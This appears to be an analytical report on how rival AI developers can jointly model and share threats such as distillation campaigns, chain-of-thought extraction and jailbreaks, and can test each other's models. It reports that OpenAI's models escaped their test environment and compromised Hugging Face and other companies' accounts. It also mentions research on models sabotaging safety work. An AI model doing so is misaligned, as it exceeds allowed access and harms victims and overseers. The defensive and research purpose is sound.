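Companies often use different names for the same attack. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers usually hide the full text from users. Google calls attempts to extract this text "reasoning trace coercion", Anthropic calls them "chain-of-thought elicitation", and the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* uses "chain-of-thought exfiltration". Organisations also report the scale of attacks in different units. Google reported prompts, Anthropic exchanges and accounts, and US agencies later reported tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Partners can't add up these figures until they agree on one unit.

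Definitions can also change who counts as an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum treats distillation as authorised if the copied model has a permissive open licence. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot AI distilled. OpenAI released that model under a permissive licence, so it doesn't belong on the list under the Forum's definition.

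Partners also have to describe attacks without exposing their own systems. The Forum's brief describes five methods of distillation and four groups of abilities that attackers want, such as agentic coding, without revealing any member's architecture. A developer can tell its partners that attackers ask for hidden reasoning without explaining how it hides that reasoning. An entry is too abstract if partners can't use it to choose a defence, as would be the case with "Attackers misuse the interface".

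Most groups will need a public version of the threat model and a restricted one. The three agencies marked their advisory TLP:CLEAR, the Traffic Light Protocol label for material that anyone may share, so smaller developers and cloud firms can use it, but so can the companies it accuses. It advises developers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and a distiller who reads this can start more slowly. Partners could publish the kind of signal they look for and keep the thresholds and account details in the restricted version.

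Some evidence can't go into either version because it would expose customers, an investigation or an intelligence source. The partners need a rule for this before the first case comes up. A workable rule could require the evidence's owner to state its claim, the type of evidence, the period covered and how confident it is. A reviewer whom all sides accept then examines the evidence and reports only whether it supports the claim. If the owner can't allow this review, the entry stays in the model as one party's claim, and nobody has to act on it.

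In their advisory, the agencies accuse Chinese companies of distillation "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction and offer government awareness only as an inference. A joint threat model could include what several developers saw the companies do and label government awareness as the agencies' inference. The inference would not change the model's defences, because a developer blocks a fraudulent account whether or not a government knows about it.

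Antitrust worries discourage joint threat assessments as well as other cooperation, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary by Senator Adam Schiff's office of a bill he is sponsoring.

### Frameworks that partners can build on

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is most useful for tracing attack paths. It arranges techniques by the attacker's purpose at each stage, from acquiring resources to extracting data, and lists mitigations. Partners can cite an ATLAS technique instead of negotiating their own description of it.

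The catalogue lags behind attackers, however. The agencies used ATLAS to describe the distillation campaigns but, SecureWorld reports, found four practices it did not cover. Distillers pooled premium subscriptions to get around regional restrictions, sent requests for many models through one central system, automatically stripped identifying metadata, and chose routes by price. A joint model therefore needs room for techniques that ATLAS doesn't yet include. ATLAS also doesn't show which attacks matter most to each partner, because that depends on the partner's assets.

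The Coalition for Secure AI's risk map starts from the system instead of the attacker. It divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, and links each risk to the parts it affects, the controls that reduce it and the party that should apply them. Google contributed material from its own security framework. The map helps with the first two steps of the procedure. It also helps with assigning work, for instance when a developer and a business that builds on its model each assume the other is filtering malicious inputs.

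RAND, a US research institute, covered attackers' resources in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop:

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals or small teams looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state services |
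| 5 | Those services' top-priority operations |

A developer can tell its partners which of RAND's security levels it aims for without describing its controls. The levels have influenced later policies. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended protections matched to them for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. Banerjee and Aarne argue that model integrity, a subject RAND's report left open, lacks a comparable framework with its own security levels, and that developers have not fully implemented RAND's advice on secrecy.

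RAND's security levels concern theft of a model's weights. A developer could reach level 5 and still lose much of what makes its model valuable, because others could train a model on its outputs without access to the weights.

### Distillation as three developers saw it

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each disclosed attempts to distil their models. If the three had built one threat model from those disclosures, the system would be a model that customers use over the internet, and its boundary would include cloud platforms and resellers. The assets would be the model's abilities and especially its hidden reasoning. Attackers can partly reproduce the abilities from enough of the model's answers, and they can use the reasoning to teach another model a method as well as a result.

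OpenAI described its findings to a congressional committee on February 12. Reuters' *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (2026) quotes the company's memo, which said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where requests came from. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. The newspaper concluded that OpenAI's attempts to block them had not ended the problem. In 2024, Microsoft's researchers had already seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

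Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day, describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in the user's own language. The range of questions suggested that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the hidden reasoning. It attributes such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, but names none of them.

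Anthropic's disclosure on February 23 gave the most detail about who was responsible. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Some prompts had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide so that the grades could be used to train another model. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans.

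| Developer | What it could see alone | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accounts tied to DeepSeek staff; disguised routers | Whether the same routers carried requests to other models |
| Google | A campaign aimed at hidden reasoning, and its wording | Who ran it, and whether they had more success elsewhere |
| Anthropic | Three campaigns with volumes, targets and likely operators | Accounts on other platforms that its own logs can't show |

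Together, the reports support a fairly specific description of the attacker as a company that wants training data for reasoning and coding, and has engineers, access to resellers and money for thousands of accounts. They also establish the attacker's method, which is to buy access through an intermediary, spread requests over many accounts, ask for reasoning or grades, and train its own model on the answers.

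Combining evidence would help most with doubtful accounts. Suppose distillers hold 200 of a developer's 100,000 accounts, and the developer's detector flags 95% of distillers and 1% of honest customers. It will flag 190 distillers and 998 honest customers, so a flagged account has only a 16% chance of belonging to a distiller. If a second developer with an equally good detector independently flags the same customer, the chance rises to about 95%. The second flag adds little if both detectors make the same mistakes, for example because both react to a proxy service that ordinary customers also use.

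Published evidence can look more independent than it is when several publications repeat one observation. Anthropic reported that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. The agencies' advisory and an October report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, include the same claim, but all three appear to describe a single observation by Anthropic. A joint model should record the original source of each observation so that partners don't count it more than once.

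The agencies added a wider view, describing campaigns that six companies have run against Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024. The companies spread their work over several providers so that no single provider would detect it, and their systems switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them. When one developer blocks them, it may therefore just send more traffic to its competitors.

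The advisory's dates are inconsistent, though. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI and Anthropic released those two models in August and September 2025, months after R1 came out. Either the period or the list must be wrong, so partners should lower their confidence in the advisory's details about individual models. The developers' own disclosures still support the general pattern.

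Defences follow from the path:

| Step | Defence | How an attacker can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Get access | Stricter checks on new accounts, especially educational, research and start-up accounts | Use keys stolen from real customers; replace banned accounts |
| Send requests | Look for repeated prompts, shared payment details and unusual usage for the subscription | Spread requests across developers; vary the wording |
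| Extract reasoning | Show only a summary; detect prompts that ask for more | Ask the model to explain or grade a finished answer |
| Train on the answers | Alter the answers given to suspected accounts | Test the quality of answers and switch routes |

The last defence needs the most care. The agencies suggest subtle changes to answers, which SecureWorld describes as shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or a change of style. The developer wouldn't tell the suspected customer. At the error rates in the example above, a developer acting on its own detector would give worse answers to about five honest customers for every distiller. It would be safer to alter answers only for accounts that a partner has independently flagged, and to use milder measures, such as an identity check, for the rest.

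The three developers would still have disagreements to record. Google wrote that distillation doesn't usually put ordinary users at risk and mainly endangers developers and service providers, while Anthropic described a threat to national security. Anthropic also named Chinese laboratories as the attackers, whereas Google saw attacks from companies and researchers worldwide. Both could be right about the attacks in their own logs, so the threat model might include two entries with different attackers.

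### Commercial loss or security threat

Critics suspect, with good reason, that developers are presenting a commercial loss as a security threat. Google calls distillation theft of intellectual property. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) finds that description loaded and says Google's report casts the company as both victim and hero. US authorities estimate that distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Osmonbekov's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) connects Anthropic's appeals for government help with doubts about how well it can defend its lead as it prepares to sell shares. The developers also trained their models on material scraped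 from the internet, often without permission, and Elon Musk accused Anthropic of stealing training data "at massive scale".

The main reply, from the Frontier Model Forum's director in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), is that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the model openly, anyone can use those capabilities, for example to attack water systems or hospitals, and the original developer can't intervene. Just Security adds that the campaigns relied on fraud, and that the Chinese military has bought dozens of systems built on DeepSeek's models. On this view, the public has an interest in stopping distillation even if the American companies behaved badly when they collected their own data.

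The reply is sound, but its force depends on how much ability distillation transfers, which Just Security concedes outsiders can hardly measure. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, a much stronger claim than the number of exchanges can support. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* compares the best US and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The US lead shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025, although the alleged campaigns continued. The lead might have grown further without distillation, so the figures don't rule out an effect, but they don't show a large one either. SCSP also acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains.

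Fake accounts and stolen payment cards show that somebody broke the rules, but they don't show that the resulting model is dangerous. A joint threat model should therefore cover only the spread of dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and each company should track lost sales in its own records. To test an entry, partners can ask whether it would still matter if the copier were a domestic start-up that kept every safeguard. If the only remaining harm is to a developer's revenue, the entry is commercial. Many of Google's cases might fail this test, but a campaign to copy network-hacking skills for a model that anyone can download would pass.

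The separation also affects the choice of defences. A group worried about revenue would try to stop all copying, while one worried about dangerous capabilities can concentrate on requests about hacking or biology. The second group also has reason to test the copied models to see which safeguards survived, and such tests would supply the evidence that the present dispute lacks.

### How joint threat models go wrong

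Partners may focus on the attackers that suit the products and data they already have. The three February disclosures concentrate on traffic through the developers' own interfaces, which is what their monitoring records. A security firm that sells traffic monitoring would have a further reason to rank attackers who use those interfaces first. Google reported no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed groups it tracks, but it might not have detected a group that quietly copied data from inside a network. Partners can reduce this bias by listing assets and attackers before anyone discusses products, and by keeping entries on the list even when they have no data about them.

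Insiders are easy to leave out of a joint threat model, partly because no company likes to describe its own staff as a danger in a document its rivals will read. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). None of the defences in the distillation table would have stopped an employee with legitimate access. A joint model can list "an employee with access to weights or training methods" as a standard attacker for every member, so that no company has to admit to a particular case.

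A developer's own models now also belong on the list of possible attackers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) note that OpenAI later disclosed that the models had also compromised accounts on other companies' platforms. A threat model that listed only people as attackers would not have covered this incident.

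A threat model can also go out of date quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that by June, Anthropic had attributed at least 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, more than in the three February campaigns combined. In September, Anthropic reported an Alibaba-linked campaign of 151 million exchanges between May and July. The periods overlap, so partners shouldn't add the two counts, but the growth would justify revising the threat model early.

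The changes in method matter more than the growth. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), some laboratories bought transcripts from proxy operators, who had saved their customers' conversations without permission. Others secretly sent their own users' requests to Claude and trained on the replies. Requests from real users lack the repetitive wording that exposed the February campaigns, and a laboratory that buys transcripts may never send Claude a request.

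The new methods also weaken Google's February judgement that ordinary users face little risk. Some of the conversations that laboratories passed to Claude contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and state-affiliated bodies. A revised threat model would add customer data as an asset and proxy operators as attackers. It would also need a defence outside the developers' own systems, such as warning customers that cheap resellers may keep and sell what they type.

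## Exchanging threat information between rival developers

Partners with a shared threat model know which attacks to expect, but they still have to warn each other when one happens. The warning must include enough detail for a rival to defend itself, but not so much that it harms the sender.

### From one firm's finding to a rival's defence

Suppose an analyst at a developer notices 40 accounts sending the same jailbreak, a block of text that gets the company's model to give working advice on breaking into networks. The FMF has not published a procedure for this case, so the steps here follow common practice in security exchanges.

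The analyst starts with triage, which means deciding whether the finding is real, whether it affects anyone else and how urgent it is. The jailbreak works in 31 of 50 attempts, so it is real. It also works on another company's open-weight model, which suggests that other commercial models share the weakness. 40 accounts are already using it, so a warning next month would come too late. If the event might also trigger a legal duty to report, the company's lawyers deal with that separately. Triage also helps the recipients, since the Frontier Model Forum warns that a sharing scheme with a vague mandate can overwhelm its members with information they can't act on.

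Next, the company removes whatever would identify customers or help a competitor commercially.

| In the company's own records | In the version for partners |
|---|---|
| Full conversations from 40 accounts | The jailbreak text, without the users' own requests |
| Names, email addresses and payment cards | Coded identifiers that partners can compare with their own |
| The model's name and release date | "A current model" |
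| Success in 31 of 50 attempts | The same figure, because partners need it to judge priority |
| The score at which the input filter lets text through | "Input filters miss it" |

A developer can easily remove too much from a note before sharing it. Without the attack's success rate and the date it was first seen, a partner could not tell whether to call in staff at the weekend. One practical check is whether an engineer at the rival could reproduce the attack from the note alone.

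The sender then attaches a handling label. Most security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels for how widely a recipient may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol and issued the current version in 2022.

| Label | Whom the recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody beyond the individuals who received it |
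| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues in the same organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | Those colleagues, and clients who need it to protect themselves |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender. The labels have no legal force of their own, so compliance depends on trust unless a contract requires it.

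AMBER+STRICT would suit the jailbreak at first, since anyone who learns the text can use it. The choice between AMBER and AMBER+STRICT matters most for members that are also cloud providers. Under AMBER, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could warn business customers who run vulnerable models on their cloud services, but under AMBER+STRICT they could only protect their own systems. Once the main developers have fixed their models, the sender can relabel the finding GREEN so that smaller developers get it too.

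The Traffic Light Protocol limits who may see a finding but not what they may do with it. An engineer entitled to read a finding could also use it to improve a product. A hub for rivals therefore needs rules on use as well, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement lists "covered uses", the purposes for which a recipient may use what it learns.

The company sends the labelled note to the hub. Staff there check that it fits an agreed category and contains no customer data or product plans. They can also remove the sender's name, although with only six members the others may guess who sent it. The hub then passes the note to a named contact at each of the other firms. A day's delay matters little for a jailbreak, but it can make a list of accounts useless if the attackers replace them quickly.

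A developer that receives a report of a jailbreak should check it before acting, by testing the jailbreak on its own models and searching past logs for it. The repair is urgent if several accounts have already used it. If the jailbreak fails in every test, the developer can record it and take no further action. Checking also catches the sender's mistakes. A developer that blocked every account matching a partner's indicators would also block legitimate users whenever those indicators were wrong.

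A recipient can add the text to an input filter within hours, but attackers will soon reword it. Generating variants and training the model or its filters on them gives longer-lasting protection but may take weeks. Either repair can block legitimate security work, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help with its investigation in July 2026. A recipient should therefore test a new filter on such work before deploying it.

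Finally, the recipient tells the sender, through the hub, whether the jailbreak worked, whether it appeared in the logs, which variants also work and when a defence went live. The sender can test its own fix against those variants. Feedback also makes it easier to notice withholding, the weak point in the game between rivals. A partner that receives ten warnings and never reports that a jailbreak worked or appeared in its logs is probably not cooperating, though it may have been very lucky.

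### The FMF agreement

The FMF's exchange is the main working example among rival AI developers. All six members signed the agreement in March 2025, and only they take part. Sharing is voluntary and covers three categories: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data; threats, meaning the people and methods behind attempts to get into or manipulate a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at hacking or at developing biological weapons.

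In its original announcement, the Frontier Model Forum limited the exchange to information about major risks to national security and public safety. A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot swear would presumably not qualify.

The agreement lists nine covered uses. A recipient of the jailbreak in the example could use it in all nine ways:

| Covered use | What a recipient could do with the jailbreak |
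|---|---|
| Threat detection | Search logs for the text and profile the accounts behind it |
| Safer model development | Generate variants and train the model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Write a plan for the day the attack appears on its own platform |
| Model evaluation | Add the jailbreak to automated tests |
| Safeguards | Train input filters to catch it |
| Safety research | Study why the same text works on different models |
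| Safety guidance | Revise internal rules and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring | Set alerts for accounts that behave in a similar way |
| Vulnerability assessment | Look for the same gap in its other products and close it |

Most entries in the FMF's list expressly limit the recipient to safety and security. The entry on safety research is looser because it also covers evaluating capabilities. A recipient might learn that a certain kind of training had given a rival's model strong hacking skills. It could properly test its own models for the same skills, but its staff would also learn something about how to train its next model, and they would still know it when they returned to product work. For findings about capabilities, limiting who reads them probably protects the sender better than limiting what readers may do with them.

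The list leaves out pricing, advertising and general product improvement, so a member could not use a shared finding to tell customers that a rival's model is unsafe. It also leaves out lawsuits and briefings to governments, so a member that wanted to sue someone for distilling its model would presumably need its own evidence or the sender's consent.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that the first year of sharing had supported members' work on safer models. By May, the Forum was claiming that the exchange had already produced concrete improvements at member companies. It gave no examples either time, so the stronger claim has no more published evidence behind it than the earlier one.

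The agreement's text is not public either. The FMF has also not disclosed how many findings members have shared in each of the three categories, how quickly recipients act on them, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether all six members contribute or only some do, whether anyone checks that recipients keep to the covered uses, or whether the FMF could expel a member for withholding findings. The FMF has good reason to keep live findings secret, since they would show attackers which jailbreaks the developers have noticed, but yearly totals would help attackers very little.

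In February, the Frontier Model Forum also announced a trial of sharing with other frontier developers. It wants to pass on tools that are too sensitive to publish as well. In May it was still working on the expansion, and in September the latest item in its website's news list was still the February update, so the trial had apparently either not begun or begun without an announcement. xAI would be an obvious candidate, because US agencies list its Grok models among the targets of distillation and it therefore has logs that the members lack. But the members would have to trust one more rival with every finding they send.

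### The exchange on distillation

The best-documented use of the FMF's channel is the exchange on distillation between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Bloomberg Law reported on April 6, 2026. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) followed a day later but relied on Bloomberg's reporting, so the two articles are effectively one source. The strongest evidence is OpenAI's confirmation that it took part, which Roya News reported.

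None of the three companies has published a list of what they exchange. Payment details, network addresses and descriptions of typical prompts would all help, and using them to detect unauthorised access is a covered use.

The exchange did not stop distillation. The Alibaba-linked campaign that Anthropic reported in September ran from May to July, after the sharing began. Sharing may still have helped the three firms find campaigns sooner, but outsiders cannot judge this without knowing when each firm detected them and whether a partner's indicator helped.

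### CISA's playbook

The US government had offered a channel for sharing threat information before the FMF's members signed their agreement. CISA published its playbook for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative on January 14, 2025. The agency had prepared for it in 2024 with two exercises in which officials and companies rehearsed their response to AI security incidents. The playbook covers the sharing procedure and the protections that apply to what partners submit.

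Anyone can read the playbook, which is meant for international partners and ordinary companies as well as developers. A firm can find out in advance what will happen to its information, whereas outsiders know the rules of the FMF's agreement only in outline. But a company that fears regulation may hesitate to send a government agency an early, ambiguous finding that it would show a rival's security team.

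It is doubtful whether anyone still uses the playbook. CISA asked partners to build it into their own procedures and to send comments to help improve it. Almost two years later, CISA does not appear to have published a revised edition, and no company seems to have publicly credited the playbook with a warning or a repair. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI mentioned CISA when they disclosed the July 2026 intrusion. Geller reported in November that CISA had been absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force, which also suggests that the administration is building its AI security work elsewhere. CISA does not seem to have withdrawn the playbook, so a partner could still follow it, but before sending anything it should confirm that somebody at the agency is handling such reports and that the legal protections still apply.

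### Finding the same attackers on two platforms

Attackers may be far rarer than the one account in 500 assumed in the distillation example. Suppose two developers each have the same 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are hostile. Each developer's detector catches 80% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. One detector alone flags 80 hostile accounts and 9,999 honest ones. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are hostile, is 80/10,079, or about 0.8%.

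If the developers act only on customers that both detectors flag, they catch 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flag 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the honest ones. The flagged group then contains 64 hostile accounts and about 100 honest ones, so precision rises to about 39%. Recall, the share of hostile accounts caught, falls from 80% to 64%.

In general, if n detectors all have to agree, precision is

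100 × 0.8^n / (100 × 0.8^n + 999,900 × 0.01^n).

A third developer makes other rules possible:

| Rule | Hostile accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% | 80% |
| Two detectors, both agree | 64 | 100 | 39% | 64% |
| Three detectors, all agree | 51 | 1 | 98% | 51% |
| Three detectors, at least two agree | 90 | 298 | 23% | 90% |

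With three developers, requiring any two to agree catches more attackers and flags far fewer honest customers than relying on one detector.

At ten minutes per account, a reviewer would need about 1,680 hours to check one detector's list, but only about 27 to check the accounts that two detectors both flag. The developers should still have someone review the shorter list instead of closing the accounts automatically, because 100 of its 164 customers have done nothing wrong.

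These figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that the developers can link each customer's accounts on the two platforms. If half of the attackers use different details at each firm while honest customers do not, the two detectors agree on only 32 hostile accounts. Recall falls to 32% and precision to about 24%.

The second assumption is that the detectors make their errors independently. Suppose both detectors count use of the same proxy service as a warning sign, so that an honest customer flagged by one has a 10% chance of being flagged by the other, instead of 1%. The joint list then includes about 1,000 honest customers, and precision drops to 6%. Partners can test for this by reviewing a sample of joint flags and checking how often both detectors were wrong for the same reason.

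### Matching accounts without revealing them

One developer could send the other its list of 10,079 flagged customers to find the 164 that both detectors flag, but this would reveal the whole list to a competitor, and more than 99% of the people on it are honest customers.

The simplest protection is to hash the identifiers before sharing them. A hash function turns an email address or card number into a string of characters that looks random. The same address always produces the same string, so the firms can compare strings instead of addresses. However, anyone who obtains a hashed list can hash guesses and look for matches. IPv4, the older internet addressing system, has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and a modern graphics card can hash all of them within seconds. This makes a hashed list of network addresses almost as easy to read as a plain one. Email addresses are harder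 to guess, but leaked customer lists from other websites provide plenty of candidates. The partners can mix a secret key into the hash to keep outsiders from guessing, but both need the key to compare their lists, so either can still test guesses against the other's list.

Private set intersection (PSI) is a family of methods that avoid this problem. In one common version, each firm keeps a number secret from the other, a for firm A and b for firm B. Both first hash every identifier to a number h, and they do all arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime p.

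1. A raises the h of each of its flagged accounts to the power a and sends the results to B.
2. B raises what it receives to the power b and sends it back in the same order.
3. B also raises the h of each of its own flagged accounts to the power b, shuffles the results and sends them to A, which raises them to the power a.
4. A compares the two sets. Every number is now h^(ab), so an identifier on both lists gives the same result in both.

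For example, let p = 23, a = 3 and b = 5, and suppose one customer's email address hashes to 4. A computes 4³ and sends the remainder after division by 23, which is 18. B computes 18⁵, which leaves 3. For the same address on its own list, B computes 4⁵ and sends the remainder, 12, and A computes 12³, which also leaves 3. The numbers match, so A knows that B has flagged the same customer. An address that hashes to 9 would give 6.

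Real systems use far larger numbers, so nobody can work out the secret powers. B cannot test guesses against A's list because it does not know A's secret power, a. At the end, A knows which of its flagged accounts B has also flagged, and B knows only how many accounts A flagged, unless A tells it more. In the example with a million customers, 9,915 of A's flagged accounts would stay private. The technique is well established, and Google has used a version of it to warn people about leaked passwords without seeing the passwords.

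PSI finds only exact matches, so a stray capital letter can hide a match unless both firms format addresses the same way first. An attacker who uses a different email address at each firm will not match. Payment details may work better against distillers, since Anthropic found that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods. A dishonest partner could also add names to its list to learn whether a rival has flagged them. If the rival had entered its whole customer list, the partner would learn which of those names are customers. The firms should therefore enter only flagged accounts, and the hub should limit how many each may submit. The matches are still personal data, so privacy law applies.

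PSI also does not show why a firm flagged an account, so the partners still need to exchange descriptions of the attackers' behaviour. Otherwise, each may take the other's false alarm as confirmation. No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it uses PSI to match accounts. The Frontier Model Forum says that its technical infrastructure keeps exchanges secure and confidential, but does not explain how.

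### Hugging Face and OpenAI in July 2026

The intrusion at Hugging Face tested how Hugging Face and OpenAI communicate when both have incomplete information. At first neither company knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, and neither has described any arrangement between them for such a case. OpenAI's technical report and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) together give most of the dates.

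| Date | What the companies told each other or the public |
|---|---|
| July 9–13 | The intrusion takes place |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses it publicly, says that it has told law enforcement, and does not know who is responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about one of its own tests, with no visible link to Hugging Face |
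| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials in files from its investigation and contacts the company again; the two compare evidence |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |
| July 27 | Hugging Face publishes a detailed technical timeline |
| July 28–29 | OpenAI adds further details; Hugging Face corrects a point about a third company |
| Late August | OpenAI's full technical report is out |

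The companies made the connection on July 20 by matching identifiers. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found. It also reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and an account OpenAI was examining on a third company's service. Three kinds of evidence therefore supported the connection, whereas a single match might have been a coincidence because stolen credentials circulate widely.

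If Hugging Face had sent even a short list of server names to the major AI developers under a TLP:AMBER label, OpenAI could have searched for them at once, which might have saved three days. The two companies were already in contact on July 17, but OpenAI was asking about its own data, and Hugging Face's public post of the day before had listed no indicators. It is not clear when Hugging Face first noticed the server's name or whether it recognised the name as OpenAI's. Hugging Face also had no obvious channel for sharing such a list. The FMF's exchange was open only to members, and the US government had just announced Gold Eagle, as Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported on July 15.

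OpenAI went public the day after the two companies matched their evidence, at considerable cost to its reputation. It was less clear at first about how it had found out, writing that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. Its later technical report shows that the July 19 alert did not point to Hugging Face, and that the link emerged only after the two companies compared evidence.

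The public accounts took longer to agree. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the two companies' descriptions of how the intruder got in differed materially, and that OpenAI did not say which data its models had accessed or for how long. A week later, Hugging Face published a timeline that ran to 23 pages when Forlini printed it, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post. Only OpenAI's update named the product whose flaw its models had used to reach the internet, a detail that defenders running the same product needed.

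Other affected companies also had to clarify their involvement in public. Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, told reporters that its systems had been accessed. Hugging Face then revised its timeline to clarify that the intruder had used a customer's poorly secured code on Modal's platform and had not compromised the platform itself. OpenAI said that its models had used four accounts on four outside services and that it was notifying the owners directly. A partner that names a third company in a draft should show that company the passage before publishing, even if this delays publication by a day.

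Hugging Face also asked OpenAI for the agents' full execution traces (step-by-step records of what they did) and $100 million worth of computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27. The traces would have helped Hugging Face check that it had found all the damage, but would also have revealed a great deal about an unreleased OpenAI model.

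OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's timeline and gave the company access to OpenAI models with fewer restrictions on security work, which addressed the refusals that had slowed the investigation. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of the intrusion, and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour independently. Outside reviewers can examine records that a company will not give to the victim, and partners could agree on such reviewers in advance.

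Faster contact in July would have shortened the investigation, but the best chance to prevent the intrusion came earlier, inside OpenAI. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had seen models getting out of their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. A hub could not have passed on that warning, because OpenAI itself had not yet treated it as worth acting on.

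## Testing each other's models and publishing joint research

Members of a threat exchange can share only what they have noticed and taken seriously. Outside testers can catch problems that a developer has overlooked or grown used to. Felstead gives each laboratory's blind spots as a reason for rivals to test each other's models, and adds that common tests would make results more consistent.

### From choosing a model to publishing the results

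The partners first choose which models to test and how much access the testers get. With the least access, testers use the same interface as paying customers. A developer can also remove the filters around the model, let testers read its chain of thought, or share the weights. Access affects what testers can conclude. At the UK's AISI, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The researchers could read the full chain of thought of three Anthropic models, one of them still unreleased, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. If a model leaves a bug in some code, its reasoning may show whether it did so on purpose, so a finding that GPT-5 did not sabotage the work would rest on less evidence.

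The partners then agree which safeguards to relax. Most commercial models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters check their inputs and outputs. Testers may learn little about the model itself while these filters are on. Turning them off lets testers see how the model behaves, but they can't then conclude that a customer would have received the same answer, so the published report should state which filters were off.

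The testers then write a test plan, which lists the tasks, the settings, the number of runs, the grading method and what counts as a failure. They should fix the plan before they see any results, or they may be tempted to keep only the tests that gave striking ones. A small number of runs can miss rare failures. Even if a model passes all of 100 runs, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

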